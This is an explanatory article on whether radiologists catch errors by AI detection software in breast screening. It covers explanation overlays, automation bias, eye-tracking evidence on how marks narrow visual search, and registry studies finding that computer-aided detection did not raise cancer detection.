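# Do human reviewers catch AI errors when shown explanation overlays?

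## What is an explanation overlay, and what counts as catching an error?

An explanation overlay is anything that software draws on or beside the material under review to show what an AI model found or relied on. It may be a small circle around a suspicious spot on a breast X-ray or a highlighted sentence in a written answer. In both cases a person makes the final decision, so that person needs to notice when the model is wrong. Overlays are meant to make this easier.

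Whether that hope holds is a separate question from whether the display improves reviewers' average performance, because a display can raise the average and still make reviewers worse on the cases where the model fails. Mammography (breast X-rays) is well suited to studying both questions, because radiologists have had access to machine marks since 1998 and later cancer diagnoses show who was right.

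### What the reviewer sees

The simplest overlay is a mark (a circle, box or symbol) on a place the software flags as suspicious. Older papers call it a prompt. Marks came into breast screening with computer-aided detection (CAD), the software that flagged spots on mammograms before deep learning. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual routine in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader, typically a radiologist, interprets the mammogram without the marks, then turns them on to check for anything overlooked, and revises the assessment if necessary.

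Newer software scores the regions it highlights. In 2024, the US medical device regulator (FDA, 2024) cleared Transpara 2.1.0, a deep-learning program that highlights suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions and gives each one a region score from 1 to 100. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. Readers may consult the highlights and scores before, during or after examining the images themselves.

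A heatmap is a coloured layer meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's output. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, shades suspicious areas in colour or grey and adds an abnormality score for each breast. Under its indications for use, physicians look at the display only after finishing their initial read.

Some systems suggest a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied radiologists who saw an assessment category suggested by AI. The experiment included 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms (HealthDay, 2023). A suggested category may come with or without a heatmap. A category alone gives reviewers advice but nothing to check against the image, so researchers should be able to measure any extra benefit of a heatmap by comparing the two versions.

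Marks, region scores and heatmaps show where to look, some with a grade attached, but they don't explain why a place is suspicious. Radiologists already have a vocabulary for such reasons. In the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), a mass with a "spiculated" margin has lines radiating from it, while a "circumscribed" mass has a sharp edge along at least 75% of its margin. If software reported a spiculated margin, the reader could check for radiating lines, whereas a circle around the same mass doesn't identify a feature to check.

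Heatmaps fall somewhere between the two. A red patch over a mass may give the reader little more information than a circle would, although Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommends explainable AI on the grounds that it lets radiologists understand an algorithm's reasoning. Where the model has missed a cancer, there is usually no mark or colour at that spot for the reader to inspect.

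Readers sometimes treat a mark that shows where to look as a reason for suspicion. CAD's makers intended the marks only as cues to look, and the device label warned users not to dismiss a finding because the software hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues analyzed 5,839 reading reports from a British CAD trial and found that readers were more likely to call a lesion malignant when CAD had marked it, even if they had also considered that lesion without CAD. In an earlier observational study, one reader said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

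### From X-ray to recall

In England, women aged from 50 up to their 71st birthday are invited to breast screening every three years. According to *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), the official description of the programme, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast and two readers assess them. Most women then go back to routine screening. The rest are recalled for further tests: a clinical examination, more imaging and, where needed, a needle biopsy.

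*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) describes 22,673 screened women. At least one of two radiologists saw an abnormality in 6.3% of them, and those cases went to a consensus conference. After the conference, the radiologists recalled 3.1% of all the women screened. Further tests found cancer in 115 women, about 5 per 1,000 screened and roughly one in six of those recalled.

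American radiologists record their judgement using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard vocabulary and scale that the American College of Radiology maintains.

| BI-RADS category | Next step | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | More images, or earlier mammograms for comparison | Not applicable |
| 1: Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
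| 2: Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3: Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4: Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis | From 2% to under 95% |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | Tissue diagnosis | 95% or more |
| 6: Known cancer, proven by biopsy | Treatment and follow-up | Not applicable |

Statistical summaries reduce this scale to two values, abnormal or not. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which pool US registry data, count categories 0, 3, 4 and 5 as abnormal. If a model suggests category 4 for a category 5 case, the category is wrong, but the patient gets a biopsy either way. A study that scores exact categories will therefore report errors that a study of recall decisions would not.

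The two standard measures for the yes-or-no version are sensitivity, the share of cancers that the reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the reader calls negative. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* gives a sensitivity of 86.9% (6,367 of 7,323 cancers) and a specificity of 88.9% for 2007 to 2013. For CAD, sensitivity is the share of cancers that it marks in the right place, and specificity is the share of normal cases on which it puts no mark.

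Registries can produce such figures because later results show whether the reader was right. For most suspicious recalls, a biopsy determines whether the woman has cancer. A cancer the reader misses may appear later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one. The English guidance on these cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), reports that about 9 cancers per 1,000 women are found at screening and about 3 per 1,000 in the interval. Few other fields where people check AI output have comparable evidence of which answers were correct.

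The key is imperfect, though, because most interval cancers are not clear reading errors. According to the same guidance, about 80% of women with interval cancers had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram, and another 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them. Only 7% had a cancer that most readers would have detected, or about one clear reading error per 5,000 women screened. Counting every interval cancer as a reader's mistake would therefore overstate the number of errors many times over.

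There are around a hundred normal examinations for every cancer, so an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal. A reader who trusts the absence of marks will rarely find out when that trust was mistaken.

### Four outcomes and the catch rate

On any case the model can be right or wrong, and so can the reader. That gives four combinations.

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Both reach the correct answer | Reader overrides good advice |
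| **Model wrong** | Reader catches the error | The error goes through |

To fill in such a table, researchers need a rule for what counts as wrong. Alberdi and colleagues count CAD as right on a cancer if it marks the place where the cancer is, even if it marks other places too. If CAD marks nothing, or only the wrong places, that is a model miss. Any mark on a normal case is a model false alarm. Readers are right when they recall a woman with cancer or don't recall a woman without it.

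This rule scores a decision as correct even when the reader recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. In the British trial, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were of this sort, with or without CAD. If the software had marked only the harmless spot, the reader would be counted as catching an error when they had accepted the software's mistake.

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors on which the human reviewer still gives the right answer:

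catch rate = P(human right | model wrong)

Model misses and model false alarms need separate catch rates because, in screening, false alarms far outnumber misses. In the manufacturer's tests on standard digital mammograms, which the FDA published, Transpara found 97.4% of cancers at a setting with 70% specificity. At those rates, in a group of 10,000 women of whom 90 have cancer, the software would miss two or three cancers and flag nearly 3,000 women without cancer. A pooled catch rate would therefore almost entirely measure how well readers dismiss false alarms.

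A catch rate also means little without a baseline. Cancers that software misses are often faint or hidden in dense tissue, and people tend to miss them too. In the British trial, CAD's errors and the readers' errors were strongly correlated. A low catch rate might therefore be due to the display or just to hard cases. Researchers can account for difficulty by having readers go through the same cases unaided, with no machine output, and using their score on the cases the model got wrong as the baseline.

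In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to estimate how often readers fail when CAD fails. They showed 20 readers 60 cases with CAD marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of those. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, far below their usual level, and the researchers could not tell whether the marks had misled the readers or the cancers were nearly invisible. They then had 19 other readers assess the same cases without marks, and this group recalled 68% of the cancers. The difficulty of the cases explains part of the low score, since even 68% is below the 80% or so that is usual in practice. The marks probably explain much of the rest, although the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random.

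The average and the catch rate can diverge. For example, suppose a model marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. The same readers assess all 100 twice, once without the marks and once with them.

| Invented numbers | Model marks the cancer (90) | Model misses the cancer (10) | All cancers (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found unaided | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Found with marks | 86 | 3 | 89 |

With the marks, readers detect eight more of the cancers that the model found but two fewer of those it missed, where their catch rate falls from 50% to 30%. Total detections still rise from 83 to 89, so the marks would look like a success in a study that reported only the total.

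Whether marks improve sensitivity overall depends on how often the model misses cancers. Marks raise sensitivity by 8 in 90, or about 9 percentage points, for cancers the model finds, and lower it by 20 points for those it misses. If the model misses a share *m* of all cancers, the overall change in sensitivity is 0.089 × (1 − *m*) − 0.20 × *m*. This reaches zero when *m* is about 0.31, assuming readers respond to the presence or absence of marks as they did before. A hospital could therefore see a benefit with one version of the software and none with another, even if its readers' habits stayed the same.

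The same kind of cancellation can occur in real data. The British trial found no significant effect of CAD on average sensitivity. But when Alberdi and colleagues looked at individual lesions, they found two opposing effects. Readers were more likely to judge a cancer malignant if CAD had marked it, and less likely to detect it or judge it malignant if CAD had not.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight, and they apply it to situations in which people make more errors with a computer aid than without one on the same task. This comparison with unaided performance is useful because agreement with a machine is weak evidence of bias on its own. A reader who follows advice that is usually correct will usually be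 correct too.

The bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the reader misses something because the machine did not flag it. In Conti's example, a radiologist in a busy session sees no heatmap finding on a mammogram, signs it off as negative without looking closely, and misses a small spiculated mass. In an error of commission, the reader accepts something the machine wrongly flagged, for instance by recalling a healthy woman because of a mark on normal tissue.

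Omission can happen even when the reader has looked. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers in their 2004 experiment saw an abnormality, found it ambiguous, and took the missing mark as reassurance that they need not recall the woman. Anchoring, in which an answer already seen sways the reader's judgment, can work similarly. In another of Conti's examples, a radiologist worries about faint spiculations but reports the lesion as probably benign after seeing that the AI gave it a low malignancy score. A biopsy later finds an invasive cancer.

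A single missed cancer does not prove automation bias, because readers also miss cancers when they work unaided. In the invented example, readers miss seven of the ten cancers that the model missed when they see its marks and five of the ten when they don't, so only the two additional misses can be attributed to the display. Readers can also ignore a correct warning, which human-factors researchers call disuse. In the example, readers do not recall the patient for four of the 90 cancers that the model marked correctly.

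## How do experts search an image, and how does a machine's mark change the search?

Radiologists miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot, and others after looking straight at them. A mark shows readers where to look, so it should help mainly with lesions they would not otherwise have looked at. How much it can help therefore depends on why readers miss cancers when they work alone, which researchers study mainly by tracking readers' eyes.

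An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and calculates gaze direction from the reflection off the cornea and the position of the pupil. Gaze moves in quick jumps, with short pauses (fixations) between them. People see fine detail only near the point they are fixating, so they have to look almost directly at a small, faint target, such as a lung nodule, to spot it.

### Three kinds of miss

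Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe the experiment behind the usual classification. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes while they searched chest X-rays for nodules. For each missed nodule, the researchers checked whether the radiologist had looked within 2.8 degrees of it, and for how long. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

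Kundel and Nodine classified missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them. If the radiologist never looked at the nodule, they counted a search error. A look of under 600 milliseconds was a recognition error, because the radiologist had apparently not picked the nodule out from the background. A longer look was a decision error, because the radiologist had presumably noticed something and judged that it wasn't worth reporting.

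About 30% of the misses were search errors, so the radiologist had looked at about 70% of the missed nodules. The figure usually given for missed lesions on mammograms is also about 70%. The share was higher in a more recent experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025). Its 12 Dutch screening radiologists missed a cancer 165 times when they read without AI, and in roughly 87% of those misses they had looked at the cancer.

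| Type of miss | Where the reader looked | Chest X-rays (Kundel and Nodine) | Mammograms without AI (Gommers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never at the lesion | 30% | 13% |
| Recognition error | Briefly at the lesion | 25% | 30% |
| Decision error | At the lesion for longer | 45% | 57% |

The line between recognition and decision errors is a convention. Gommers and colleagues drew it at one second instead of 600 milliseconds, and they counted any look within three degrees of the lesion's edge, a margin wide enough to include some glances aimed at something else. An eye tracker also cannot show what a radiologist was thinking during a two-second look. Still, long looks at missed lesions are common. According to *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, earlier researchers found that radiologists spend longer on places where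 they miss an abnormality than on places where they detect one. One would expect this if many of them noticed the abnormality and hesitated.

Experts also search differently from beginners. Kundel and his colleagues came to think that an expert often picks up a cancer in the first overall impression of a mammogram, then searches the image to check that impression. Novices are more easily drawn to whatever stands out. In one experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, inexperienced pathologists returned to eye-catching but irrelevant regions nearly three times as often as experts did. A radiologist who looks directly at only a small part of an image may therefore be searching well, which makes it harder to interpret how a machine's marks affect gaze.

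### Why readers stop looking

No one inspects every point of an image, so each reader has to decide when to stop. Radiologists coined the phrase "satisfaction of search" for cases in which a reader finds one lesion, feels finished, and misses another that matters more. Later experiments by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues suggest, however, that the first find changes readers' decisions more than their search. Readers who had found one lung nodule were no worse at detecting further nodules, but they applied their usual threshold for reporting what they detected less consistently.

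The rarity of targets also affects when people stop searching. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the attempts to explain this pattern, known as the prevalence effect.

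People miss rare targets more often partly because they answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare. But the effect persisted when experimenters told participants to slow down or imposed a minimum wait before they could answer. Some misses are slips of the finger, though people who could correct their last answer still missed more rare targets than common ones. Wolfe and colleagues later found that rarity changed how much evidence people wanted before answering "yes", but not how well they could tell targets from other objects. In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that rarity makes searchers both more reluctant to call an item a target and quicker to give up.

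Cancer is present in well under 1% of screening mammograms, so radiologists should be prone to the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal workload of a screening service. The radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test session where half of the cases were positive. David Gur and colleagues (2003), however, varied the prevalence of several chest abnormalities and found little effect on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The two results may well both be right, because the AUC measures how well readers rank cases and could stay the same even if readers had become less willing to call any of them abnormal.

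Readers can also fail to notice something large because they are looking for something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. This is an unusual test of medical skill because no real scan contains a gorilla, but it does show that readers can look directly at something without detecting it.

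### Marks in a simple search

Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested how marks affect a search in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They had 47 people with no medical training look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy grey background. Some had help from a simulated CAD system, which marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. Because the task was simple, the researchers knew exactly where every target was and could choose which ones to leave unmarked.

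In the first experiment, the letters were hard to find. People who saw no marks found 81% of the targets. People who saw marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. Their total search time didn't change significantly, but they spent more of it on the marked places and less on the rest of the display.

This experiment measured the trade-off that the previous section illustrated with an invented example. Marks raised detection by 16 percentage points for marked targets and lowered it by 25 points for unmarked ones. Because three-quarters of the targets were marked, overall sensitivity works out to about 87%, compared with 81% without marks. By the same calculation as in that example, the gain would disappear if the system missed about 39% of the targets. Drew, however, told AuntMinnie in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the benefit for marked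 targets and the loss for unmarked ones roughly cancelled out, although the simulated system was meant to match a good commercial one.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the letters easy to find but hard to tell apart, so a mark gave information about what an item was instead of where it was. This time, people with marks were no worse at detecting unmarked targets than people without marks, but the marks didn't improve performance either.

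This is probably because people could see all the candidates at a glance and had to examine each one anyway, so they didn't overlook an item just because it was unmarked. In the first experiment, someone who skipped an unmarked area didn't know what was in it. People with marks looked at a smaller part of the display in both experiments, so a narrower search doesn't always lead to missed targets. It does when the target is hard to notice without looking directly at it, as many early cancers are.

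### Wrong marks and rare cancers

The volunteers in Drew's experiments saw targets often. Kunar and colleagues tested what happens when targets are rare, using real mammograms instead of letters. They pasted cancers into some normal images from a public database, placing each cancer where a viewer who looked at it could clearly distinguish it. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants, again without radiology training. The "CAD" was a red box that appeared with the image.

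Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around the cancer, 20% had a box somewhere else in the breast, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the normal images had a box. Participants knew that the box would usually contain the target if the image had one, and that the box could be wrong or absent. In one pair of experiments, they always looked for the same cancer. In another, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, which is closer to a radiologist's task. The table gives the share of cancers they missed when only 2% of the images contained one.

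| Cancers missed at 2% prevalence | Same cancer each time | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without any boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When participants searched for a single familiar cancer, the lack of a box did the most harm. They missed 26% of the cancers on images without a box, compared with 10% in the group that never saw boxes. They seem to have learned to treat an image without a box as normal. Their overall miss rate, weighted by how often each situation occurred, was about 11%, so the boxes didn't help them find more cancers.

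The result was different with several kinds of mass. Correct boxes cut misses from 20% to 3%, and the overall miss rate was about half that of the group without boxes. Here a box in the wrong place was worse than no box. This may be due to the process behind satisfaction of search, in which something suspicious in one place changes how a person judges the rest, but Kunar and colleagues didn't test this.

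Part of that large improvement may come from a greater readiness to report a mass rather than from better searching. Participants without boxes reported a mass on 13% of the normal images. Participants in the group with boxes did so on 47% of the normal images that had a box and 32% of those that did not, or about 36% overall. People who answer "yes" that readily will miss fewer cancers whether or not the boxes help them search. The two groups were also made up of different people, 24 in each, who varied a lot.

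It is unclear how far these findings apply to radiologists. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, had a few minutes of training, and spent a second or two on each image, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. Kunar and colleagues accept that training may protect radiologists from being misled by wrong marks, but they cite one small clinical experiment, by Bin Zheng and colleagues (2004), in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in places that CAD had not marked.

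### Radiologists' eyes with and without AI

The 12 radiologists whom Gommers and colleagues tracked were much more experienced. They had read screening mammograms for 4 to 32 years and typically read about 11,000 examinations a year. Each read the same 150 examinations twice, first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara 2.1.0, the program described in the previous section. Half of the examinations contained cancer.

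When a radiologist opened an examination, the screen showed the AI's risk category, based on the highest region score: low (under 40), intermediate (40 to 59), medium-high (60 to 79) or very high (80 and above). The AI's marks and the individual region scores appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

| Average per reader | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | under 0.001 |
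| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

To measure coverage, the researchers drew a circle with a 2.5-degree radius around every fixation and calculated how much of the breast lay inside the circles. The percentages are low partly because the screen was large and showed four views at once. The unaided readers looked directly at only about a ninth of the tissue but found more than 80% of the cancers.

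With AI, coverage fell for 10 of the 12 readers, and they spent longer on the cancers but didn't reach them any sooner. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, Gommers (2026) suggests that the readers began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after switching on the marks. The gaze data fit this explanation, as the readers covered 7.5% of the breast before switching on the marks and 4.7% afterwards.

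Gommers and colleagues interpret the change as a more efficient search, with good reason. Accuracy rose while average reading time hardly changed, and readers shifted their effort to where it was more likely to be useful. Reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for examinations in the low category and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for those in the medium-high category. Gommers said a low score "likely reassured radiologists" in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

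None of the 75 cancers fell in the low category, so readers could relax on every low-scoring examination without any risk of missing a cancer, and their specificity on those examinations rose from 94% to 98%. But in practice a few cancers will get low scores, and reassurance does harm in those cases. Gommers and colleagues warn that reduced coverage could raise the risk of missing cancers that the AI doesn't detect.

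The paper has no separate results for cancers the AI missed. The nearest thing is the breakdown by risk category, which includes four cancers the AI rated only intermediate.

| AI risk category | Cancers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | – | – |
| Intermediate | 4 | 46% | 40% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 55% | 62% |
| Very high | 59 | 90% | 96% |

Correct readings of the four intermediate cancers fell from 22 out of 48 without AI to 19 with it, a drop far too small to prove anything. The drop also comes entirely from one patient, a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined mass in her left breast. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when they read unaided, but only four did with AI. Correct readings of the other three cancers rose by one in total.

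The set had too few cancers that the AI got wrong, so adding readers would not have solved this problem. At the miss rate in the manufacturer's tests, a set of 75 would contain about two. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to choose cases on which the AI failed. A team at the University of Nottingham did so in 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, median sensitivity fell by 32 points and readers made fewer fixations.

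Marks can widen a search even when they help readers find the target sooner. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When the boxes were correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar result for CT scans of the colon, where computer-aided detection (CAD) drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

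The order of the sessions may explain some of the disagreement. Gommers's radiologists read without AI first, while Matsumoto's read with boxes first, and both groups covered less of the image in their second session. Familiarity with the task or the images could have produced part of each result. It can't easily explain why Gommers's readers spent longer on the cancers in their second session, but neither team can separate the effect of practice on coverage from the effect of the marks.

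Matsumoto and colleagues analyzed gaze only for the 96 films on which the box was correct, so their coverage figures don't show how radiologists search when the software has missed a nodule. They did record accuracy on such films, and the three readers' results differed greatly. On 12 films with a nodule that the software had not boxed, one radiologist found eight nodules when reading without boxes and only two when boxes were in use. The other two radiologists together improved slightly, from 12 correct readings out of 24 to 15. The first radiologist was the fastest of the three and, with boxes in use, found 99% of the correctly boxed nodules, up from 82%. On 12 normal films with a false box, the same radiologist's correct answers fell from seven to two.

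Together, the three readers found 20 of 36 unboxed nodules (56%) without the display and 17 of 36 (47%) with it. This modest fall hides most of the difference between the readers, because only one of them relied largely on the boxes to decide.

### The misses that marks repair and the misses they cause

If marks mainly show people where to look, they should reduce search errors more than decision errors. We can roughly check this by estimating the number of misses of each type from the total and percentages that Gommers and colleagues report.

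| Missed cancers, all 12 readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors | about 21 | about 10 |
| Recognition errors | about 50 | about 24 |
| Decision errors | about 94 | about 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

Search and recognition errors both fell by about half, while decision errors fell by only about a seventh. The differences in the mix of errors were not statistically significant, so this pattern is suggestive at best. It is plausible, though, because a mark can draw the reader's eyes to a cancer they would not have looked at, or make them look again at something they only glanced at. A reader who has already studied a lesion and judged it harmless gains less from a mark, though a high region score is some reason to reconsider.

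The AI had raised suspicion in most of the remaining misses. Of the 115 misses with AI, 31 involved cancers in the very high category and 55 involved cancers in the medium-high category, together three-quarters of the total. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the readers achieved with its help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which Wolfe remarked that the readers could apparently have had more faith in this AI in this situation. That is true of these 150 examinations, but the readers could not have known that the AI would do so well on them, and a reader who always deferred to it would catch none of its errors.

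Marks cause at least two types of error. One is the search error, in which people miss something because they never looked at it. Drew's volunteers found only 56% of the unmarked letters, and they had spent less time in the unmarked areas. Search errors should be most common for faint lesions, because a conspicuous one may catch the reader's eye even during a short search.

Marks can also cause decision errors, in which a reader sees a lesion but wrongly dismisses it. When Kunar's participants reported a mass, they also had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. In the experiment with boxes at both high and low prevalence, they correctly classified 74% of the cancers they had detected on images without a box, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else. The researchers suspect that participants took a mass's position outside the box as a sign that it was benign.

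The 50-year-old woman in the Dutch data may be a clinical example of the same thing. Five radiologists recalled her when reading unaided but decided against it after the AI rated her examination intermediate, while one switched the other way. The paper doesn't report where those five looked during the second reading, so they could have overlooked the mass that time. But they had all found the examination suspicious before, and the intermediate score is an obvious reason for them to change their minds. A display that made them look at the mass for longer might not have helped.

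## Have machine marks helped radiologists find more cancers in routine screening?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) apparently did not help radiologists find more cancers. In large American studies, they found about as many with it as without it. With newer deep-learning systems, radiologists in Swedish and German screening programmes found more cancers without recalling noticeably more healthy women. But a higher total is little evidence of how well readers catch the cancers that the software misses, because they catch so few of these that losing them all would barely change the total.

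### How CAD spread

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. In 2001, American radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, began paying extra for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, recount this history and put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

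The early studies in CAD's favour were mostly laboratory tests, in which researchers ran the software on selected mammograms and counted the cancers it marked. Those counts were high, but they measure the software's performance, not the radiologist's. In another common design, a radiologist recorded an opinion without CAD, then immediately turned on the marks and recorded a second opinion. Every cancer added at the second step counts as a benefit of CAD, but this design can't show whether the radiologist searched less carefully at the first step because they knew the marks were coming.

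### Cancer detection with and without CAD

Registries of ordinary screening avoid that problem because researchers can use them to compare finished readings made with and without CAD. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton, Taplin, Carney and their colleagues used such records for 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002.

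Seven of the facilities introduced CAD in that period. Their cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 4.20 after. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies became more common. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, so radiologists using CAD were worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing in an editorial, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

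Fenton's group then extended the work to more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities up to 2006. Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with CAD and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, CAD made no difference to the size or stage of the invasive tumours, or to how often they had reached the lymph nodes.

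CAD's defenders could still object that these were film mammograms and that many of the radiologists were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms. They analyzed 625,625 examinations read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, and linked them to cancer registries. Doctors diagnosed 3,159 cancers within a year of screening.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
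|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 85.3% (83.6 to 86.9) | 87.3% (84.5 to 89.7) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is in the last row, for in situ cancers. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. They typically show up as specks of calcium. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

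This comparison is partly between different people, since 82 of the radiologists always used CAD and another 82 never did. The other 107 used CAD for some examinations but not others, and Lehman and colleagues compared each one's readings with CAD to their own readings without it. These radiologists' sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. Their odds of calling a cancer positive were about half as high with CAD as without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

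Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The gap of six percentage points also amounts to only about 15 cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, the value for no effect.

The two sets of readings may also have differed in ways other than the use of CAD (confounding). The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations, and the unaided readings came from other sites where they worked. Those sites may have had different patients or equipment, or easier access to earlier mammograms. The researchers adjusted for the women's age, race and ethnicity and the time since their last mammogram, but not for unrecorded differences. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from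 CAD, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

If CAD did lower sensitivity, the most likely reason is that radiologists overlooked cancers it hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible mass if CAD had left it unmarked. The Lehman study can't test this explanation because it compares examinations read with and without CAD, not marked and unmarked cancers.

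One large British trial seems to contradict the American findings. In CADET II, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both by two readers without CAD and by a single reader with it. Among these women, the two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

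Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so the near-tie in CADET II suggests that CAD can make up for the missing second reader. But the trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so this benefit is an inference. The registry studies test more directly what CAD adds to a single reader, because American radiologists usually read alone. In CADET II, each method also found some cancers that the other missed.

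### Thousands of false marks

Even if computer-aided detection (CAD) had worked as well as its supporters hoped, radiologists would have had to find a few useful marks among many false ones. The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite is that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. With that increase, a radiologist who finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women would find one more. CAD would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks among those women, or two to four per woman.

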